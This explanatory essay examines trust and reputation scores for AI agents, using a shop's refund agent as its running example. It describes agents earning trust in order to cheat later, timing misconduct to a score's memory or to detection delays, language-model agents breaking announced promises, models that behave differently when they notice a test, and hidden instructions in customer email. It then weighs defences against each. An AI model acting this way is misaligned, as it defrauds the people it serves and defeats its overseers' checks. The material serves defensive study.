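
The trust-maximising plan in Chen and colleagues' simulation had a similar problem. The robot reached for the glass first, partly because a person who didn't trust it yet would probably step in and never see it fail. The goal of maximising trust led the robot to hide its weakness, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

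Defenders of these models can reply that the problem is rewarding trust, not measuring it. Mirsky and colleagues point out that models of trust can also help agents reduce trust they haven't earned. Okamura and Yamada's warnings did this. Chen and colleagues' robot also did it by dropping the bottles, because its goal was to clear the table well.

Dropping the bottles is still a kind of deception, since it makes the person think the robot can't handle bottles. The robot arm couldn't speak, but a language-model agent could tell the user which tasks it does badly. A written message was also the most effective warning in the pothole experiment.

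To lower unearned trust, however, a system must first be able to identify it. Chen and colleagues' robot could predict that it would probably drop the glass, and Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability themselves. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) notes that judging whether trust is justified requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. The shop therefore needs a trust score based on checked refunds before it can use a measure of its employees' trust. If that score is 0.80 and an employee approves 99% of the agent's proposals, the shop should improve its reviewing before it considers promoting the agent.

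## Agents that behave well in order to gain trust

Two of the men who tried to sell the fake painting on eBay had earned their good ratings partly through honest sales. Those sales were poor evidence of how the men would treat a buyer with $135,805 to spend. Jøsang and Ismail describe a reputation as an asset that its owner can cash in through one very profitable fraud.

The beta model can't allow for this, because it assumes that an agent succeeds with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on its score. After 98 correct refunds in a row, the model gives the refund agent a score of 0.99 and predicts a 1% chance that the next refund will be wrong. For an agent waiting to reach level 3, that chance could be zero before the promotion and 100% on the first $500 refund afterwards, whereas an agent that gets worse by accident doesn't time its errors to follow a promotion.

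A dishonest supplier could program a refund agent to pay accomplices. A language-model agent might also work out, without being programmed to, that behaving well now will let it do more to pursue its goals later. Either agent could exploit a trust score in several ways.

| Pattern | Example | Weakness in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating once trust is high | The agent makes only correct refunds until it reaches level 3, then pays accomplices | The score describes the past |
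| Strategic oscillation | The agent alternates good and bad behaviour so that its score stays high enough | Every threshold tolerates some failures |
| Exploiting differences in stakes | The agent is honest about $20 refunds and cheats on $500 ones | All refunds count equally |
| Exploiting delay | The agent makes many false payments before the first complaint arrives | The score is out of date |

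These patterns can be combined. Suppose the shop uses a forgetting factor of 0.95 and requires a score of 0.85. An agent that gets one refund in every 12 wrong keeps a score between about 0.86 and 0.90, so the shop will tolerate it indefinitely. If 11 of those refunds are for $20 and one is for $500, an agent that makes its mistake at random costs the shop an average of $60 per 12 refunds. An agent that always cheats on the $500 refund has a similar score but costs the shop $500 per 12 refunds.

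### Tests against deliberate cheats

Researchers used to test trust models mainly against simulated agents that cheated at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested five published models against sellers that chose when to cheat. Their simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a cheating strategy. Buyers paid in advance and found out 14 days later whether the seller had cheated them. The buyers all reported honestly and saw one another's reports, which created ideal conditions for the models that rely on such reports.

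An honest seller kept 25% of the price as profit, while a cheat delivered nothing and kept the full price. A seller that always cheated needed only a quarter of the sales to earn as much as an honest one. The table shows the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's in the second half of a 1,000-day run.

| Trust model | Cheats at random | Exploits delay | Exploits stakes |
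|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen (buyers use only their own experience) | 122% | 139% | 146% |
| Beta model | 63% | 59% | 126% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 74% | 225% |
| Yu and Singh (tracks uncertainty separately from belief) | 82% | 270% | 200% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 35% |

Sellers tried to exploit delay by being honest for 45 days, cheating for 15, and then reopening under a new name. This worked at first against the beta model and TRAVOS, but buyers soon knew enough honest sellers to ignore newcomers. Buyers were protected because they could choose among sellers, a choice that a shop with a single refund agent doesn't have.

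In Kerr and Cohen's tests, sellers exploited differences in the size of sales by being honest about small ones and cheating on large ones, while keeping a minimum ratio of honest sales to dishonest ones. TRAVOS did worst against this tactic because its buyers stop asking for reports once they have enough experience of a seller, so they missed other buyers' warnings. The beta model did better, but cheating was still more profitable than honesty. Kerr and Cohen tested the beta model with all sales counting equally, although Jøsang and Ismail had suggested giving valuable transactions more weight.

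Basic Trunits, an earlier design by Kerr and Cohen, resisted this strategy because it ties trust to the value of each sale. A seller needs enough units of trust to cover the sale, and the market holds those units until the buyer reports back. An honest seller gets them back with a few more, and a dishonest one loses them. Sellers using the delay strategy still broke even, because they received free units each time they took a new name.

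Cheating sellers could also run several strategies at once from different accounts, without knowing which trust model the buyers used. Sellers who did this earned at least 2.9 times as much as honest sellers under every model, so keeping the scoring rule secret would not have protected buyers. The result depends heavily on free accounts, which a company can refuse to its own agents. Each figure comes from a single run, though Kerr and Cohen say the results were very consistent between runs. They did not try to optimise the strategies' settings, so a determined cheat might do better.

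### TrustGuard and the length of memory

Strategic oscillation works by letting good behaviour make up for bad. In 2005, Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard*, proposed a score that is quicker to fall than to recover. It divides time into intervals and combines current conduct, history and recent change:

trust = *αR* + *βH* + *γ*(*R* − *H*)

*R* is the agent's average rating in the current interval, from 0 to 1, and *H* is a weighted average of its ratings over a fixed number of earlier intervals, called the memory. The last term is positive if the agent is doing better than its history and negative if it is doing worse. Its weight *γ* is small for improvements and larger for declines.

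One test used *α* = 0.2, *β* = 0.8, and a *γ* of 0.05 for improvements and 0.2 for declines. With these values, an agent with a perfect history that behaves badly for one whole interval falls from 1 to 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2). An agent with a history of zero that behaves perfectly for one interval rises only to 0.25 (0.2 + 0.05).

Elsewhere, Srivatsa and colleagues recommend weighting declines by more than *β*, a much harsher penalty than the one they tested. With *β* at 0.8, such a weight would push a perfect agent's score below zero after a single bad interval.

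The history can also give bad intervals extra weight. In one version, each interval's weight is 1 divided by its rating, so an interval rated 0.25 counts four times as much as a perfect one. Four perfect intervals and one rated 0.25 average 0.85 without weights and 0.625 with them.

To compare scoring rules, Srivatsa and colleagues measure what cheating costs the agent:

cost = average behaviour − average trust

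Behaviour is the share of transactions an agent carries out honestly. Suppose an agent is honest half the time, so its behaviour is 0.5. If its average trust is also 0.5, the cost is zero, because it has received all the trust its good behaviour earned. If its average trust is 0.4, the cost is 0.1. Under a plain average, trust matches behaviour in the long run, so the cost is close to zero however long the memory is, as the simulations confirmed.

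Srivatsa and colleagues simulated agents that switched between good and bad behaviour every 10 intervals, and found that the length of TrustGuard's memory made a large difference.

| Memory, in intervals | Relative cost to the cheating agent |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 3.02 |

Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that an agent does best by matching its swings between good and bad behavior to the length of the system's memory, so that the last bad spell no longer counts when the next one begins. The simulated agents kept switching every 10 intervals even when the memory was 15, so the figure of 3.02 probably overstates the protection against an agent that adapts its timing. The weights also changed between tests, from 0.2 and 0.8 at a memory of 5 to 0.1 and 0.9 at a memory of 15, so the longer memory may not explain the whole increase.

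Regular switching placed the smallest burden on the agent of the four patterns tested. Switching at random times placed 2.28 times as much burden on it, and changing at random times to a random level of honesty placed 2.08 times as much. In both cases, the agent didn't start to cheat as soon as its trust was high. A smooth rise and fall in honesty placed 1.36 times as much burden on the agent, because trust had time to fall as the agent became less honest.

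A long memory takes up storage, so TrustGuard can keep less detail about older conduct. It stores one value for the latest interval, one for the two before that, one for the four before those, and so on. Eight values cover about 256 intervals. If TrustGuard stored only the last 10 intervals, an agent that had behaved badly for 100 could recover its score by behaving well for 10. The compressed history prevents this, but an agent can still clear its record by behaving well for 256 intervals.

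Discovering bad conduct late reduces the penalty for it. The penalty fell by 10% when bad conduct stayed hidden for 5% of the memory period, and by 34% when it stayed hidden for 30%. If the shop's memory is 100 days and it learns of false refunds after 30, an oscillating agent would escape about a third of the penalty.

The cost measure doesn't account for money. An agent that handles $20 refunds honestly for ten intervals and $500 refunds dishonestly for one could lose a lot of trust and still make a large profit. A high value on this measure should reassure the shop only if the amounts at stake stay about the same.

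Srivatsa and colleagues also report a contrary result by Dellarocas, in a 2004 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management. Dellarocas showed that a reputation system works as well with feedback from only the latest interval as with a longer history. A possible reason is that if one bad report would already lose a rational trader more future business than it would gain by cheating, keeping older reports does not deter it further.

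Srivatsa and colleagues answer that Dellarocas's result assumes rational traders and error-free feedback. Some dishonest or mistaken reports will inevitably get through, and a longer history stops a few of them from ruining a good agent's score. This is a sound reason to keep a history, but the test of memory length is a separate matter. It doesn't refute Dellarocas, because the cheats in it followed a fixed pattern and didn't maximise their profit. The shop has another reason to keep a long record, since it needs to know how skilled its agent is as well as whether the supplier has an incentive to cheat.

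### Deception by language-model agents

Programmers wrote the cheating strategies in these simulations, but language models can break promises without being programmed to. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its real action. It then gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5, and saw those scores again when it made its next plan.

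Promise-breaking depended heavily on the game. The table shows each model's lowest and highest rates when all five agents ran on that model.

| Model | Lowest rate of broken promises | Highest rate of broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when the reward depended on the group's lowest effort | 96.7%, when the group split a restaurant bill |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, when the reward depended on the group's lowest effort | 61.9%, when one agent had to pay a cost or everyone lost |
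| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when agents fished from a shared lake | 98.6%, when a bar was fun only if under half the group went |

A good record in one game was therefore weak evidence about the next. Where the rates were highest, more than 90% of the broken promises already appeared in the agent's private plan. These plans may not reflect what happens inside the model, but they suggest that most of the deception was decided in advance.

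Some broken promises harmed no one. In the restaurant game, five agents each ordered a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill. Llama agents usually announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left the whole group better off than if everyone had ordered expensive meals. A score based only on kept promises would have penalised these agents.

The agents mostly did not build trust first and exploit it later. Claude agents broke every promise in the first round of the restaurant game, 6% in the second and 12% to 28% after that. In the game where agents could contribute to a shared pool, GPT and Claude both broke nearly all their promises at first but kept most of them by the end. Only GPT became more deceptive over time, in the game where one agent had to take a loss for the group. The share of promises it broke rose from 10% to more than 30%, but it had planned only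 4.5% of those broken promises.

The trust scores also measured whether agents did what they announced, which is narrower than good conduct. When GPT and Claude played the restaurant game together, both ordered expensive meals in every round. At first they announced cheap ones, but by the fourth round they announced their orders truthfully. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although their orders and earnings hadn't changed. The refund agent could similarly earn a high score for honesty by announcing that it would approve every claim and then doing so.

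A lone Llama agent in that game tended to believe the others' announcements and base its orders on them. It earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each, and almost nothing among four Claude agents. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, even though the Llama agent could see how the others had behaved. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* found a similar problem in repeated negotiations. Agents that kept trust scores identified a hidden adversary within a few games, but without guidance on how to use the scores, they did not do significantly better than agents without scores.

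*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) studies behavior closer to the strategies that Kerr and Cohen programmed. It put language-model sellers in a market that relied on reputation alone, without telling them to exploit it, and examined their reasoning for plans to do so.

| What the sellers intended to exploit | Rate |
|---|---|
| The end of their time in the market, when reputation no longer matters | 100% |
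| The chance to return under a new name | 63.4% |
| Differences in the value of sales | 23.2% |
| The delay before bad results affect reputation | 16.2% |

These are intentions, not completed frauds, so they don't show how much money buyers would lose. Shi, Zhang and colleagues likewise warn against using their rates as estimates for working systems. Their prompts told each agent to maximise its own outcome, an instruction a shop would not give its refund agent. Given both studies, it is unsafe to assume a language model will ignore the incentives a trust score creates, but neither study shows how often deployed agents earn trust in order to abuse it.

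### When an agent knows that someone is watching

A good record is weaker evidence if the agent can tell when its behaviour is being assessed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests of eight models on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's newer models broke the rules less often than its earlier Claude Mythos 5. But they also raised the possibility that the task was a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. The institute therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

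Noticing a test is harmless if the model would have behaved the same anyway. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic examined its models' internal states during automated audits and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction, and a shop would need to know both to correct a trust score.

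Suppose the shop thinks there is a 1% chance that its refund agent would cheat whenever it believed nobody was checking. An employee reviews 200 refunds and finds no cheating. This result should reassure the shop more if such an agent would often fail to notice that it was being checked.

| How often a cheating agent would fail to notice | Chance that it gets through 200 refunds without cheating | Chance that the shop's agent is a cheat after a clean record |
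|---|---|---|
| 1% of refunds | 13% | 0.14% |
| 0.1% of refunds | 82% | 0.8% |
| Never | 100% | 1% |

In the last row, the shop has learned nothing from the 200 refunds about whether the agent would cheat. This is usual at level 1, where the agent knows that an employee approves every payment. The shop can still use the record to see whether the agent judges refunds correctly. But a dishonest agent promoted to level 2 knows that the checking has become lighter, so the shop also needs evidence from level 2.

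### Hostile input to a trusted agent

An honest agent can also cause a fraud, however good its record, if it obeys a hidden instruction in a customer's email. The attacker avoids the burden that TrustGuard imposes, because the agent has already done the honest work. The agent with the best score is the most attractive target, since it can pay out the most without approval. Its score may fall afterwards, but this doesn't affect the attacker, who can move on to another agent.

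A lower score wouldn't fix the weakness either. The shop has to limit what outside text can make the agent do, as *AGENTCAP* does with payment details, and test the agent with hostile messages.

### What each defence leaves open

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting evidence by stakes | Using many small successes to hide a large failure | An agent that has never had a chance to cheat on a large task |
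| Delayed credit | Gaining trust from payments that later prove false | Agents that are willing to wait |
| Unannounced checks | Behaving well only under supervision | A single large fraud that the sample misses |
| Ceilings | Unlimited losses from any cause | Repeated losses below the ceiling |

Weighting evidence by stakes exposes the agent that cheats on one refund in every dozen, each time for $500. Its refunds are 92% correct by number but only 31% correct by value. The shop has to know the stakes, however, and the size of a payment can be a misleading measure of them. A $20 refund that sends a customer's address to a stranger may do more harm than a $500 overpayment.

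Kerr and Cohen describe another problem, which they call surplus trust. A seller may earn more trust than it needs for its honest business, and it can then cheat and lose the surplus without losing any sales. A shop could cap an agent's trust, but an agent at the cap would have less to gain from further good work.

Delayed credit means a refund doesn't count as a success until the shop has had time to discover a problem. The shop can also limit the total value of refunds whose results it doesn't know yet, much as Basic Trunits does by holding trust until a sale is complete. If complaints can take 30 days and the agent pays out $8,000 a day, about $240,000 in refunds will be unconfirmed at any time. The agent would reach a $5,000 limit on the first day, and employees would have to approve nearly every refund after that. The method suits tasks whose results are known quickly.

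Unannounced checks work best when the shop picks refunds at random after the agent has decided them and before the money goes out. Nothing in the claim can then reveal that it is a test, as an artificial test case might. The agent may even know how often the shop checks. Suppose a false refund brings the people behind the agent a gain of *g*, and getting caught costs them *d* in lost business. If the shop checks a fraction *f* of refunds and its checks catch every false one, cheating brings in (1 − *f*)*g* − *fd* on average, which is zero or less when

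*f* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *d*)

If getting caught costs a supplier $950, the shop needs to check 5% of $50 refunds and about 34% of $500 refunds to deter false ones. An outside attacker would not lose that money, so the checks would not deter them, but they would still limit the damage. If an attacker had the agent make forty false $50 refunds, the shop would have an 87% chance of checking at least one.

None of these methods can deter a supplier that no longer needs the shop's trust, for example because its contract ends next week. The $2,000 daily ceiling still limits the shop's loss to $2,000 if it checks every evening, or $60,000 if it waits 30 days for complaints. The shop can reduce this risk by lowering the ceiling before the contract ends, even if the agent has a good score.
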